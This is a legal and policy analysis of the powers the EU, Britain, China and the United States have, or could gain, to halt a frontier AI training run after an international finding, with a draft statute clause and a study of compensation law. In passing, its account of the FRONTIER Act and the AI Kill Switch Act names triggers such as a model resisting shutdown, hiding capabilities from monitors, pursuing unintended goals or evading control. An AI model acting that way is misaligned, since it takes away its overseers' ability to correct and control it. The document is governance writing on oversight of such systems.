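The EU AI Act gives the European Commission strong powers over general-purpose models on the EU market, but probably none over a new model that has never been released. Under Article 90, a panel of independent scientists may send the Commission's AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. The Commission does not have to act on the alert, but it may then demand documents and test the model itself.

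Under Article 93, if the evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, meaning one large enough to affect the EU as a whole, the Commission may request that the provider reduce it. The Commission may also request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026.

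Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act is the obstacle to a halt, because it excludes research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. Other parts of the Act do concern the period before release. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP, which may be before training ends. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to address risks that may stem from their "development", and the Commission's guidelines count the main training run as part of a model's lifecycle.

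These provisions give the Commission an argument for stopping a training run if the developer is further training a model it already sells in Europe. For an entirely new model, the exclusion is too explicit to get around. The Commission could still warn the developer that it would keep the finished model off the EU market, which might persuade a company that expected large European sales.

An international finding could prompt an alert under Article 90 of the EU AI Act, since the scientific panel may rely on any well-reasoned evidence. The Commission would still have to do its own evaluation before it could require a provider to reduce a systemic risk. National authorities may have more freedom to act before a model reaches the market. German police laws, for instance, let officials act against a concrete danger to public safety, but a court would expect evidence of a specific harm likely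 to happen soon.

### Britain's new clause and its old emergency law

In October 2026 the British government proposed a late addition to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that the clause would let the government inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, require them to test their own models and penalise those that refuse. Smith, who objects to how little time Parliament had to debate the clause, says it would cover developers as critical suppliers, so if an energy company or data centre used a model, both the model and its developer could fall within the bill. A model still in training is not yet supplied to anyone, so the clause would probably not cover it unless its developer was already a critical supplier.

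Ministers do not want to go much further. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law to slow or regulate frontier AI (Constantin, 2026, *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*). He feared that Britain could lose access to the newest models under such a law, and he opposed a legal requirement for independent testing before release. His position is in tension with a clause that lets the government require tests, but the two are compatible if ministers mean to reserve that power for models that essential services depend on.

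Britain has a broader power in the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. If an emergency is happening or about to happen, ministers can make regulations that prohibit "specified activities" or allow property to be taken. An emergency includes an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare in the United Kingdom, such as loss of life or disruption of energy supplies or communications. The regulations must be urgent, necessary and proportionate. They lapse after seven days unless Parliament approves them, and after thirty days in any case, although ministers can make new ones.

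These words cover a training run in a British data centre if the danger is close enough, and an international halt finding would be good evidence that it is. But Britain did not use these powers even for COVID-19, and passed a special statute instead. A court would ask whether a model with two months of training left threatened an emergency that was "about to occur". The powers would also reach few of the largest runs, because most of them are in other countries.

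### China's overlapping controls

China licenses AI mainly when companies offer it to the public. Under rules in force since August 2023, a generative AI service that could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. Regulators can suspend a service that breaks the rules. The same rules exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a developer could train a model for months before these controls applied.

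China's security laws could apply earlier in development, including during training. The Data Security Law of 2021 provides for reviews of any data processing that may affect national security, and training a model consists largely of processing data. The results of these reviews are final. The National Security Law of 2015 allows similar reviews of "key technologies". Research ethics rules in force since December 2023 require expert review of certain high-risk AI projects during development, and an institution's ethics committee can suspend a project.

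None of these rules refers to dangerous capabilities or international findings, but they give officials enough discretion to act with little delay even without a specific power. Regulators can also summon a company's managers and tell them what to do. A developer would be unlikely to persuade a Chinese court to intervene. Other governments should worry more about whether Beijing would choose to stop a run, and how they would know, than about whether it has the power to do so.

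China's export powers have the same limits as the American ones. The Export Control Law of 2020 and a separate catalogue of restricted technologies let the government stop companies from sending certain algorithms and technical data abroad. The government could use them to keep a saved model in the country, but not to stop anyone from training one there.

### The powers compared

| Power | Does it reach training? | Trigger | Could a halt finding support its use? |
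|---|---|---|---|
| US Export Control Reform Act | Only through the untested weapons theory; otherwise it covers transfers and foreign staff | A licence requirement, which a letter can impose on one company | Yes, as a reason for acting, but it adds no new power |
| IEEPA | Probably not, for an American developer using its own chips | A declared emergency with a largely foreign source, and a foreign interest in property | As evidence of the threat |
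| Defense Production Act | Indirectly, by diverting computing power | A need connected with national defence | Weakly, unless the government needs the chips itself |
| California and New York frontier-AI laws | Reporting duties only | The size of the model and of the company, or a safety incident | No |
| EU AI Act, Articles 90 and 93 | Not for a new model; arguably for further training of one already on sale | An expert alert or the Commission's own concern | Yes, as grounds for an alert |
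| UK clause of October 2026 | Probably not | The developer's role as a critical supplier | Perhaps, as a reason to inspect or test |
| UK Civil Contingencies Act | Yes, in Britain, for up to thirty days at a time | An emergency that is happening or about to happen | Yes, as evidence of danger |
| Chinese security reviews | Probably yes | Officials' view that national security may be affected | Yes, if the government chooses to rely on it |
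| Chinese export controls | No | The transfer of a listed technology abroad | Yes, as a reason to restrict transfers |

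## What would a statute for international AI halts need to say?

A statute for international AI halts would need to define which findings count, require an American official to act on them within about a day, and provide for a judge to review the official's order soon afterwards. No bill in Congress does this, but several would let the government stop training based on its own judgement, and a halt statute could borrow much of their wording.

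### Two bills from July

The most detailed text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four colleagues in July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in the House energy and commerce committee. Under section 8, the Secretary of Commerce "may" suspend a company's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model after finding in writing that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

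A risk is catastrophic if the model could foreseeably help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon that is not publicly available, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without human oversight, or a model that evades control. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. The risk must therefore exist now or soon, but the harm could be months away, which makes the definition suitable for a model still in training.

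The bill's definition of a frontier model is less well suited to halting a training run. The power covers "development", but the bill defines a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations and that someone has made available or used in commerce. A developer stopped 60% of the way through training would argue that no such model exists yet. The government would answer that the bill also covers companies that have "initiated the training" of one, and that a power over development would be almost useless if it began only when development ended. The government has the better argument, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding "or is being trained" to the definition.

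Other parts of section 8 would work well in a halt. An order also covers models the developer makes by modifying the original or by training substantially on its outputs, so the developer could not continue the run under another name. The order also binds anyone who knows of it and acts in concert with the developer, which might include a cloud company.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, gives the Secretary of Homeland Security the power to order shutdowns, but only after a "covered incident". These include incidents such as a model resisting a shutdown, hiding a capability from its monitors or pursuing a goal nobody intended, as well as unintended conduct by a model that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in damage. Events during structured testing do not count. An international halt finding would probably rest largely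 on tests, so it would often fail to trigger this power.

The Kill Switch Act lists three actions: stopping a model from running, cutting off its users and shutting it down. The list is not exhaustive, but it does not mention training. The bill also covers only companies that earned at least $500 million from such technology in the previous calendar year, which would leave out a well-funded developer that had sold very little.

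| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Duration of an order | 45 days at most, then renewable periods of 90 days | No limit |
| First challenge | Hearing, if the developer applies within 10 days; decision within 30 more | Petition within 48 hours; decision within 5 days |
| Court review | Federal district court in Washington, normally only after a final order | D.C. Circuit, if the developer applies within 60 days |
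| Civil penalty | Up to $10 million per violation per day | Up to $20 million a day |
| Criminal penalty | Up to ten years in prison and $1 million per violation, if wilful | None |

### Newer and stricter proposals

In October Anthropic circulated its own draft, which would leave the decision to a judge. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), the Commerce Department would have to ask the federal district court in Washington to suspend a model. The threat would have to be imminent and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from control. The draft uses the same figures as the FRONTIER Act, 50 people or $1 billion. It would bar every other federal body from suspending a model's development, deployment or internal use, so it seems a judge could stop training.

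Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed giving the government power to block risky training and requiring developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November, according to Targeted News Service. On the same day, Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares these two bills with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require developers to get a licence before releasing an advanced model. All three bills would give the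 Commerce Department power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws, so California could still add its own halt power.

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to regulating training itself. Hashim and colleagues report that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, could require companies to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development. Computing power is an input, so the center could presumably adopt a treaty's compute ceiling without a new act of Congress. The Commerce Secretary would gain the power to issue emergency halt orders almost immediately, but most of the other powers would not take effect for 18 months.

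In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar summarise their bill, which would pause advanced AI development without waiting for a finding about any particular model. The pause would last until a new federal agency had working rules, and the bill would ban superintelligence permanently. Individuals would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty". The bill's definition of superintelligence includes any system that can match human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", and some people would say that current models already do.

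Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, raises a similar problem with bans on self-improving AI. He asks whether using a coding agent to improve a training pipeline would count, and is unsure what a ban without a clear definition would prohibit. An international finding about a named run would avoid much of this problem, because the developer would not have to work out whether the law covered its model.

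None of these bills is close to passing. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that senators had drafted their own bill, which would let the federal government block unsafe models. Two weeks later, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that the talks had stalled. Any bill that has not passed will lapse when the new Congress convenes in January, but members are already planning their next attempts, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026).

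### No role for an international finding

Neither July bill mentions an international determination. The FRONTIER Act refers to international "best practices" only as something developers should include in their safety plans. Sanders and Casar would make it American policy to seek agreements against superintelligence, but their summary describes no provision that would give decisions made under such an agreement force in domestic law. Hashim and colleagues describe no such provision in the newer bills either.

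The July text of the FRONTIER Act could obstruct a later halt statute. It makes section 8 the "exclusive means" by which any federal official, including the President, may restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. Another law can authorize such a restriction only if it "expressly refers to this section". The government could therefore no longer use export controls on that ground, as it arguably did in June 2026. A halt statute would also have to name section 8, or developers would argue that every halt order was unenforceable.

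The bill's compute threshold has a similar problem, because officials may raise it but not lower it. If a treaty body cut its ceiling to 10²⁵ FLOP, the Commerce Department could not lower the bill's threshold to match.

### Should a judge decide first?

The case for requiring a judge is that whoever holds the power to order a halt might misuse it. Under the FRONTIER Act the Secretary has to consult an Under Secretary for AI Security, but the Secretary appoints that person and can ignore the advice. For up to 45 days, no court can review the order except on constitutional grounds. A developer spending $200 million a month could lose about $300 million in that time because of a mistake, or because officials disliked the company. Anthropic has reason to worry about this because the government restricted its models in June.

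The bill's supporters can point out that Congress receives each order within three days, that the Secretary has to justify it at the hearing, and that the Secretary cannot issue a second provisional order on the same facts. The exclusivity clause would also remove the looser powers that officials might otherwise stretch. A developer would probably be safer from political abuse under section 8 than it is now, though less safe than under Anthropic's draft.

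Critics on the other side think these powers would come too late. *Congress moves at tech pace: the FRONTIER Act*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the government would learn much about incidents but "still only act on large events". This is a little unfair to section 8, which requires only a risk of great harm, but it applies better to the Kill Switch Act. In September the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined other organisations in asking Senate leaders for binding government standards, saying that AI companies "cannot be trusted" to set their own rules. The News International points out that Anthropic's draft would regulate Anthropic itself.

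Prior court approval need not be slow, because federal judges can issue temporary restraining orders within hours. Proof is the greater difficulty, because in the first days the government might have only a worrying test result, and the developer would have most of the information needed to explain it away. Even a careful judge could wrongly refuse the order for lack of evidence.

Under American surveillance law, the Attorney General can approve foreign-intelligence wiretaps in an emergency without waiting for a judge, but must apply for the court's approval within seven days. A halt statute could similarly let an official stop a training run at once. The order would lapse unless a judge approved it within a week.

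An international finding would weaken a developer's claim that a halt was motivated by a political grudge. But the developer might instead claim that rival countries had voted to stop it, so the statute would need to let a judge consider either claim.

### From the finding to the order

A model clause would first limit which findings count. The international body would have to adopt a finding under a named article of the treaty and publish it in an official register. The finding would have to identify the developer and the run, and state which treaty limit or dangerous capability it concerned. The clause should apply whether the treaty calls the finding binding or only a recommendation. If a finding covered a class of runs, the Secretary would need longer, perhaps 72 hours, to identify the developers.

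The Secretary of Commerce is the natural choice to certify findings, because most of the bills place the main powers in that department. The July FRONTIER Act is a poor guide to staffing, though. Another LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, observes that the office that would run the whole system appears in a single line of the definitions. Lorica expects agencies to struggle to hire people who understand frontier models. But certification would require few of them, since they would compare the finding with the statute rather than retest the model.

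Certification should be a duty. The core of the clause could take the duty-to-act wording suggested earlier and add two exceptions, for a wrong run and a breach of procedure:

> Within 24 hours after a halt finding enters the register, the Secretary shall certify it and order the developer to suspend the run, unless the finding names the wrong run, departs from the treaty's procedure or falls outside the criteria in this Act.

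A Secretary who refused to certify a finding would have to send written reasons to Congress and the international body on the same day. If the Secretary did nothing, the decision could pass to the Under Secretary. The statute should not treat silence as certification, because that would make the finding bind the developer automatically. A president determined to prevent a halt could still dismiss both officials.

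The order should take effect when the developer receives it, before any hearing. The Supreme Court accepted a similar arrangement in *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), where a statute required officials to order an immediate stop to mining that endangered the public. A mine operator could ask for temporary relief and was entitled to an answer within five days. The Court held that the danger justified acting before a hearing, as long as one followed promptly.

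Fines alone might not make a developer obey. The running example costs about $6.7 million a day, and the FRONTIER Act's maximum fine of $10 million a day for a single violation would add $600 million over the last 60 days. A company that expected several billion dollars from the finished model might pay that. The Kill Switch Act's fine would add $1.2 billion over the same period. The FRONTIER Act's other remedies should work better. Once the government shows a violation, the court "shall" order compliance, and executives who wilfully continued would risk prison.

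### Checkpoints and secret evidence

Developers routinely save checkpoints, which are copies of a partly trained model. The statute should require them to save one every day during any very large training run and to record where each copy is. This duty would apply whether or not a halt finding existed, so it would raise no question about delegating power to an international body. Because a recent checkpoint would always be available, a developer told to halt would also have no excuse for continuing to a convenient stopping point.

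Once an order arrived, the developer would save a final checkpoint and stop within 12 hours. The Kill Switch Act requires a company to preserve a model's weights and operating records after an order, but a halt order should also restrict what the company does with them. The developer could not copy the checkpoint, send it abroad or run it, except for approved safety tests with a limit on computation. One way to enforce this would be to encrypt the checkpoint with two keys, one for the developer and one for the government. Sanders and Casar want their new agency to supervise the destruction of superintelligent systems. Because destruction is irreversible, a halt statute should not allow it until the courts have finished with the case.

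Secret evidence is harder to handle. At a hearing under section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary must give the developer "all information" behind the order. That is fair to the developer, but a halt finding might draw on another government's intelligence or on tests of a competitor's model. The Secretary would then have to disclose this material or do without it. American sanctions law, by contrast, lets the government show classified evidence to a judge without showing it to the person under sanctions.

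The model clause should give the developer the full results of any tests on its own model. Lawyers with security clearance would see the rest of the evidence on its behalf, and the judge would see everything. The judge should quash any order that depends mainly on evidence that neither the developer nor those lawyers have seen. For this to work, the treaty would have to require the international body to give its evidence to national courts. If the body refused, the Secretary would have to defend the order without the evidence needed to justify it.

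### The hearing, and how a halt ends

The order would lapse unless the Secretary won a judge's approval within seven days of serving it. At that stage the judge would decide only whether the finding met the statute's criteria and had reasonable grounds. A full hearing would follow, with a decision within 30 days of service. The Secretary would have to show that the evidence supported the finding, and the developer could call its own experts. If the judge cancelled the order, the United States might be in breach of the treaty, so negotiators should write national court review into the treaty.

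An order upheld at the hearing would last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it only if the international body had reviewed the evidence again, including any tests on the saved model, and confirmed its finding. If the body withdrew the finding, the order would end within a day. A Secretary who still thought the model dangerous would need to use a separate domestic power, such as section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, and meet its conditions.

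Congress should also provide for the treaty's failure. If the United States withdrew, new findings would have no effect under American law, but existing orders would continue for 60 days while the Secretary reviewed them under American criteria. The treaty could also fail while still in force, if another member let its own developer ignore a finding and left American companies to halt alone. The statute could let the President suspend the duty to certify after reporting to Congress which country had ignored which finding, and for how long. A president might use a violation as an excuse to stop certifying findings, so the suspension should not cancel orders already in force.

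### Sixty days, two ways

In the running example, the international body issues its finding on day 0, when the developer has completed 60% of a $1 billion run, with 60 days left. The timetable below assumes that the Secretary wants to act and that the developer uses all the time allowed for its challenge.

| Day | FRONTIER Act, July text | Model clause |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The finding has no legal effect | The finding enters the register, and the Secretary has 24 hours |
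| 1 | The Secretary serves a provisional order | The Secretary certifies the finding and serves the order; the developer saves a checkpoint and stops |
| 8 | The order continues without court review | A judge has approved the order, or it lapses |
| 11 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing | The developer prepares for the full hearing |
| 31 | The Secretary is considering the challenge | The judge decides the case; the order can last another 90 days |
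| 41 | Last day for the Secretary to decide the challenge | The order continues |
| 45 | The Secretary issues a final order, and the developer can go to court | The order continues |
| 121 | The order continues | The order lapses unless renewed |
| 135 | The order lapses unless renewed | |

If the Secretary is willing to act, both systems stop the run equally fast, before it reaches 61%. Under the model clause, however, the developer could resume on day 8 if the judge rejected the order. By then it would have lost about $47 million if its costs had continued at the full rate. Under the FRONTIER Act, it might have to wait until day 45 just to argue that an unfinished model is not a frontier model, because that argument concerns the statute rather than the Constitution.

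The Secretary would also face a deadline, because a final order is possible only while the provisional one is in force. If the Secretary had not issued the final order by day 46, the developer could restart, and the Secretary could not stop the run again without materially different facts. The developer would finish about six and a half weeks late.

The FRONTIER Act normally requires the Secretary to give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, which would also delay a halt. Two weeks of notice would let the run go from 60% to about 69%. The Secretary can skip this step by explaining in writing why the risk is too urgent, and an international finding would help make that case.

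Under the FRONTIER Act, a Secretary who did not want to act could let the run finish on day 60. An independent evaluator who judged the risk imminent would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, but the Secretary could decline to act. The model clause would require the Secretary to put any refusal in writing on day 1 and justify it under one of the three exceptions.

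## Would a halted developer be owed compensation?

Under American or European law, a government would probably owe a developer nothing for a lawful 90-day halt if the developer knew when it began the run that officials could stop it. A permanent halt would give the developer a stronger claim, particularly if officials took control of the model or destroyed it. Foreign shareholders might also have claims under investment treaties, which send disputes to arbitrators instead of national judges. The likely bill matters for safety as well as fairness, because a minister who expects to pay a billion dollars may wait for better evidence before acting.

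### When a halt becomes a taking

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from taking private property for public use "without just compensation". This clause applies to takings that are otherwise lawful, so a developer relying on it would be seeking money, not permission to restart. The developer would sue in the Court of Federal Claims. In *Dames & Moore*, the Supreme Court left companies free to seek payment in that court's predecessor.

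Courts find a taking most readily when the government occupies or seizes property. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California had taken farmers' property by letting union organisers onto their land for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The farmers did not have to show a large loss. The federal government also had to compensate a coal company after seizing its mine during the Second World War to avert a strike. But it owed nothing to the owners of the gold mines it closed in 1942, because it never took possession of them. A halt order looks much more like the gold-mine closure.

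A regulation can also be a taking if it leaves land with no economically beneficial use. In *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), a man had paid $975,000 for two residential lots, and a law passed two years later stopped him from building on them. The Supreme Court held that the state must pay for a total loss of this kind unless existing property or nuisance law already ruled out the use.

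A developer would find it hard to rely on *Lucas*. Its chips could still do other work during a halt. The Court also remarked in that case that owners of personal property, meaning property other than land, should expect that new regulation might make it worthless, and chips and model weights are both personal property.

A halt could still become a physical taking, depending on how the government secures the saved model. The Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property, so the government would probably have to pay if it took the weights for its own research. A developer might even object to a checkpoint that needs a government key to open, since the company couldn't open its own model without the government. The government's best reply is *AmeriSource v. United States* (2008), in which a federal appeals court refused to compensate a drug wholesaler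 whose medicines expired while prosecutors held them as evidence. A statute could reduce the risk by leaving the encrypted copy with the developer and forbidding officials to use it.

### Thirty-two months at Lake Tahoe

Most halts would be temporary, and property owners lost the leading case on temporary bans. A planning agency stopped nearly all building on sensitive land around Lake Tahoe for 32 months while it worked out how to protect the water. The owners of about 400 vacant lots argued that this was a total taking of their property for those 32 months. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council, Inc. v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency*, Stevens (2002) wrote for six justices that this argument would turn every planning delay into a total ban. He reasoned that a court has to consider the whole property, including the years after the ban, and that land "will recover value as soon as the prohibition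 is lifted".

Chief Justice William Rehnquist, dissenting, compared the ban to a government lease of the land, for which the government would have had to pay. He counted a later court injunction as part of the ban, which brought its length to almost six years, and pointed out that the "permanent" ban in *Lucas* had lasted less than two years.

Stevens's reasoning applies less well to AI than to land. A lakeside lot is worth about as much after a ban as before it, but a model released three months late may already be behind its rivals. Stevens also thought that a general moratorium was less likely to single out individual owners, whereas a halt order may name only one company. He also accepted that courts should perhaps view a moratorium longer than a year with "special skepticism".

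The Lake Tahoe owners argued only that the ban was automatically a taking. When a restriction is not automatically a taking, courts weigh the factors from *Penn Central* (1978), in which New York City refused to let the owner of Grand Central Terminal build an office tower above it and did not have to compensate the owner. Mondaq's *Supreme Court Issues Significant Rulings on Eminent Domain Issues* lists the factors as the economic impact on the owner, the interference with "investment-backed expectations", and the character of the government's action.

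### The reprocessing plant that never opened

The closest precedent for a halted training run is a nuclear plant at Barnwell, South Carolina. Allied-General Nuclear Services began building it in 1971 to reprocess used reactor fuel, recovering the uranium and plutonium. The company had a construction permit but needed a separate licence to operate. In April 1977, with the plant nearly complete, President Jimmy Carter deferred commercial reprocessing indefinitely because foreign governments might use the plutonium to make nuclear weapons. That December the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ended most of its licence proceedings. The company sued the United States for $500 million (Yannello, *Allied-General Nuclear Services v. United States*).

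A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 1988 on two independent grounds. It held that nobody has a right to use property in a way that endangers the public, and that the company had built the plant knowing that the commission had to consider national security before granting a licence. Officials had encouraged the project but had never promised the licence. The US Department of Justice's *Allied-General Nuclear Services v. United States of America* (1988) defended both grounds in the Supreme Court. *NL Industries, Inc. v. the United States* (Nichols, 1988) concerns a supplier that had built a costly fleet to carry used fuel to Barnwell. The same policy made the fleet useless, and the supplier also lost its case. Cloud companies and chip lessors could expect similar treatment in a halt.

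The argument about public danger is weaker now than in 1988, because the Supreme Court held in *Lucas* that a state cannot avoid paying for a total loss merely by calling the use harmful. The argument about expectations has weakened less, but it relied on a licensing system that American AI developers do not have. A developer that started a run today could truthfully say that it had no statutory warning of an international halt. If Congress passed a halt statute, developers would have that warning before starting any later run.

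Warning developers in advance that their training may be halted would not settle whether they are owed compensation. Stevens quoted Justice Sandra Day O'Connor's view that the timing of a regulation is relevant but not decisive. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a special benefit for which growers must surrender part of their crop. Congress could probably warn developers that it may interrupt their training, but it could not require them to hand over their models without payment as a condition of being allowed to train.

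Sanctions law is more favorable to the government. The Treasury froze the American assets of Chris Paradissiotis, a Cypriot, because he had become a director of a company that Libya controlled. The assets included options to buy 2,250 shares in his American employer. The Treasury refused to let him exercise them, and they expired in March 1997. *Chris Paradissiotis v. United States* (Bryson, 2002) held that the government owed him nothing, because sanctions would have little force if their targets could claim back what they lost.

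Paradissiotis received the options in 1985, before the sanctions existed, but Bryson assessed his expectations as of 1990, when he took the step that exposed him to the rules. A judge could similarly consider what a developer knew when it started the run, not when it bought the chips. The comparison is limited because an American company training a model in Texas is not the agent of a hostile government. Ordinary safety closures may be a better guide. In *Golden Glow Tanning Salon v. City of Columbus* (2022), a federal appeals court held that a Mississippi city did not take a salon's property by closing it for about seven weeks early in the pandemic.

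### Putting numbers on the running example

The figures below are assumptions, meant only to show the scale of a possible claim. During a halt, $5 million of the run's $6.7 million daily cost would continue, mostly as rent for chips and buildings. The finished model would earn a profit of $300 million a month for a year before something better replaced it. After a permanent halt, the developer would need 30 days to find another use for the chips.

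| Assumed loss | 90-day halt | Permanent halt |
|---|---|---|
| Idle hardware | $225 million to $450 million | $150 million |
| Lost compute | Up to $7 million | $600 million |
| Delayed or lost profit | $90 million to $900 million | $3.2 billion |

The lower figure for idle hardware applies if other jobs cover half the cost. Daily checkpoints limit the compute lost in a temporary halt to about one day's work. A three-month delay costs $90 million if the model still earns a full year's profit and capital costs 10% a year. It costs $900 million if a rival overtakes the model on the same date as it would have without the halt. In a permanent halt, the developer loses $3.6 billion in profit but saves the $400 million it would have spent on finishing the model. It could not also claim the $600 million already spent, because it had to spend that money to earn the profit.

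On these assumptions, a 90-day halt would cost the developer about $320 million to $1.36 billion, or 10% to 42% of the $3.2 billion that the unfinished run was worth on the day of the order. Courts seldom find a taking on losses of this size. In *CCA Associates v. United States* (2011), the federal appeals court that hears most of these cases considered an 18% loss too small. A judge might also compare the loss with the value of the whole company, and for a large developer it would be a few per cent of that at most.

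The other *Penn Central* factors would be less one-sided. A developer that began its run before the halt statute existed could argue that the order upset its reasonable plans. The character of the order would favour the government to the extent that it prevented harm and left the property in private hands, but the developer would stress that it alone had to stop. The government should still win a case about a single 90-day order. Its position would weaken with each renewal, and during the fifth order the halt would pass the one-year mark that troubled Stevens.

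A permanent halt would destroy the value of the training run but not of the chips. The same appeals court faced a similar claim after a 1999 ban on catching Atlantic swordfish with drift gillnets. ELR's *Conti v. United States* (2002) reports that the ban was not a taking of the fisherman's permit, boat or nets. A developer would have to persuade the court to treat the partly trained model as separate property, which would have lost all its value. If the developer had also started the run before the halt statute, it would have a fair chance of winning some compensation.

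A mistaken halt could leave the developer worse off than a justified one, because the Takings Clause applies to authorised government acts and Congress has generally not let companies claim damages for bad regulatory decisions. If a judge cancelled an order because it named the wrong run, the developer could restart but might never recover the cost of the lost days. A federal appeals court reduced this disadvantage in 2024, when it let landlords seek compensation for the CDC's eviction ban even though the CDC lacked the power to impose it.

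### Property rights in Europe

The European Convention on Human Rights also protects property, but its court distinguishes between depriving owners of property and controlling how they use it. A state must normally compensate owners if it deprives them of property. If it only controls use, it must strike a fair balance between the interests of the owner and the public, and it can often do so without paying compensation.

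In the main sanctions case, *Bosphorus v. Ireland* (2005), the Turkish charter company Bosphorus Airways had leased a Boeing 737 from Yugoslavia's national airline and sent it to Dublin for maintenance. Ireland impounded it in 1993 under an EU regulation that carried out UN sanctions on Yugoslavia. Bosphorus was an innocent party and lost about three years of a four-year lease. The European Court of Human Rights treated the impounding as a control of the use of property and found no violation. EU law had left Ireland no choice, so the court presumed that Ireland had respected the convention as long as the EU protected rights to an equivalent standard.

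The presumption covers only what a state is strictly obliged to do. A government with a duty to act on a halt finding might benefit from it, but a government that chose to follow a recommendation would have to justify the halt without the presumption. The halt body would also need safeguards comparable to those of the EU, including a way for the developer to be heard.

Estonia limited, on security grounds, how long the mobile operator Elisa Eesti could keep using equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecoms manufacturer. In March 2026 Advocate General Tamara Ćapeta of the EU Court of Justice classed this as a limit on the use of property. According to the court's press release, she thought such a company is in principle owed nothing unless the burden is disproportionately heavy. Covington's *CJEU Advocate General indicates that communications network operators can lawfully be required* (2026)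 reports that she relied on the time Estonia had allowed, which ran to the end of 2025 for 5G equipment and the end of 2029 for older networks. Her opinion does not bind the judges, whose ruling was expected before the end of 2026, according to Mondaq's *EU court to clarify EU boundaries on national security measures*.

A Danish court was more sympathetic to the company. Xu (2026), in *Danish court orders state to pay telecoms firm US$12m for Huawei gear*, reports that in June the Eastern High Court awarded TDC NET 80 million of the 195 million kroner it had sought over a 2023 order to remove Huawei equipment from its fibre network. The court stressed that TDC NET had been building the network in good faith since 2011, ten years before the security law took effect, and that the order was "specifically directed" at the company. The judges applied Denmark's constitution, which guarantees full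 compensation for expropriation.

A halt order would name a single company, as the Danish one did, and would give it hours to comply, whereas Estonia allowed years. But a 90-day halt would be temporary, and a developer that started after the halt law took effect could hardly claim to be surprised. Claims against the EU itself would be harder still, because *FIAMM* left almost no room for compensation for lawful legislation.

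### What foreign investors could claim

Investment treaties let investors from one country bring claims against another country's government, so an American developer could not use one against the United States, but its foreign shareholders might be able to. American trade agreements with Singapore and South Korea allow investor claims, but the United States has no such agreement with Japan or the United Arab Emirates. The US government also maintains that minority shareholders cannot claim for the company's own losses.

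A developer training abroad could seek the protection of a suitable investment treaty by investing through a subsidiary in a third country, if it did so early enough. Philip Morris moved its Australian business under a Hong Kong company after Australia had announced plain packaging for cigarettes, and in 2015 arbitrators dismissed its claim as an abuse of process. This route is mostly closed within the EU because the EU Court of Justice ruled in 2018 that arbitration between EU investors and member states under such treaties conflicts with EU law.

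Investors usually make two complaints. One is indirect expropriation, in which the investor keeps legal ownership but loses most of the value or control of the investment. The other is breach of "fair and equitable treatment", which covers arbitrary or discriminatory conduct, unfair procedure and, according to many arbitrators, breaking specific assurances.

Governments have won important cases about public health. In *Chemtura v. Canada* (2010), the arbitrators rejected every claim by an American company that had sold lindane, a pesticide for canola seed, until Canada withdrew approval for it. They found that lindane had brought in only a small part of the Canadian business's sales and that the regulator had acted in good faith amid growing international concern about the chemical. In *Philip Morris v. Uruguay* (2016), the tobacco company challenged rules that limited each cigarette brand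 to one version and required health warnings over 80% of the pack. It lost and had to pay $7 million towards Uruguay's costs. The arbitrators held that Uruguay could rely on the WHO's tobacco convention and the evidence behind it without doing its own research on each measure. One arbitrator dissented in part because he thought the one-version rule was arbitrary.

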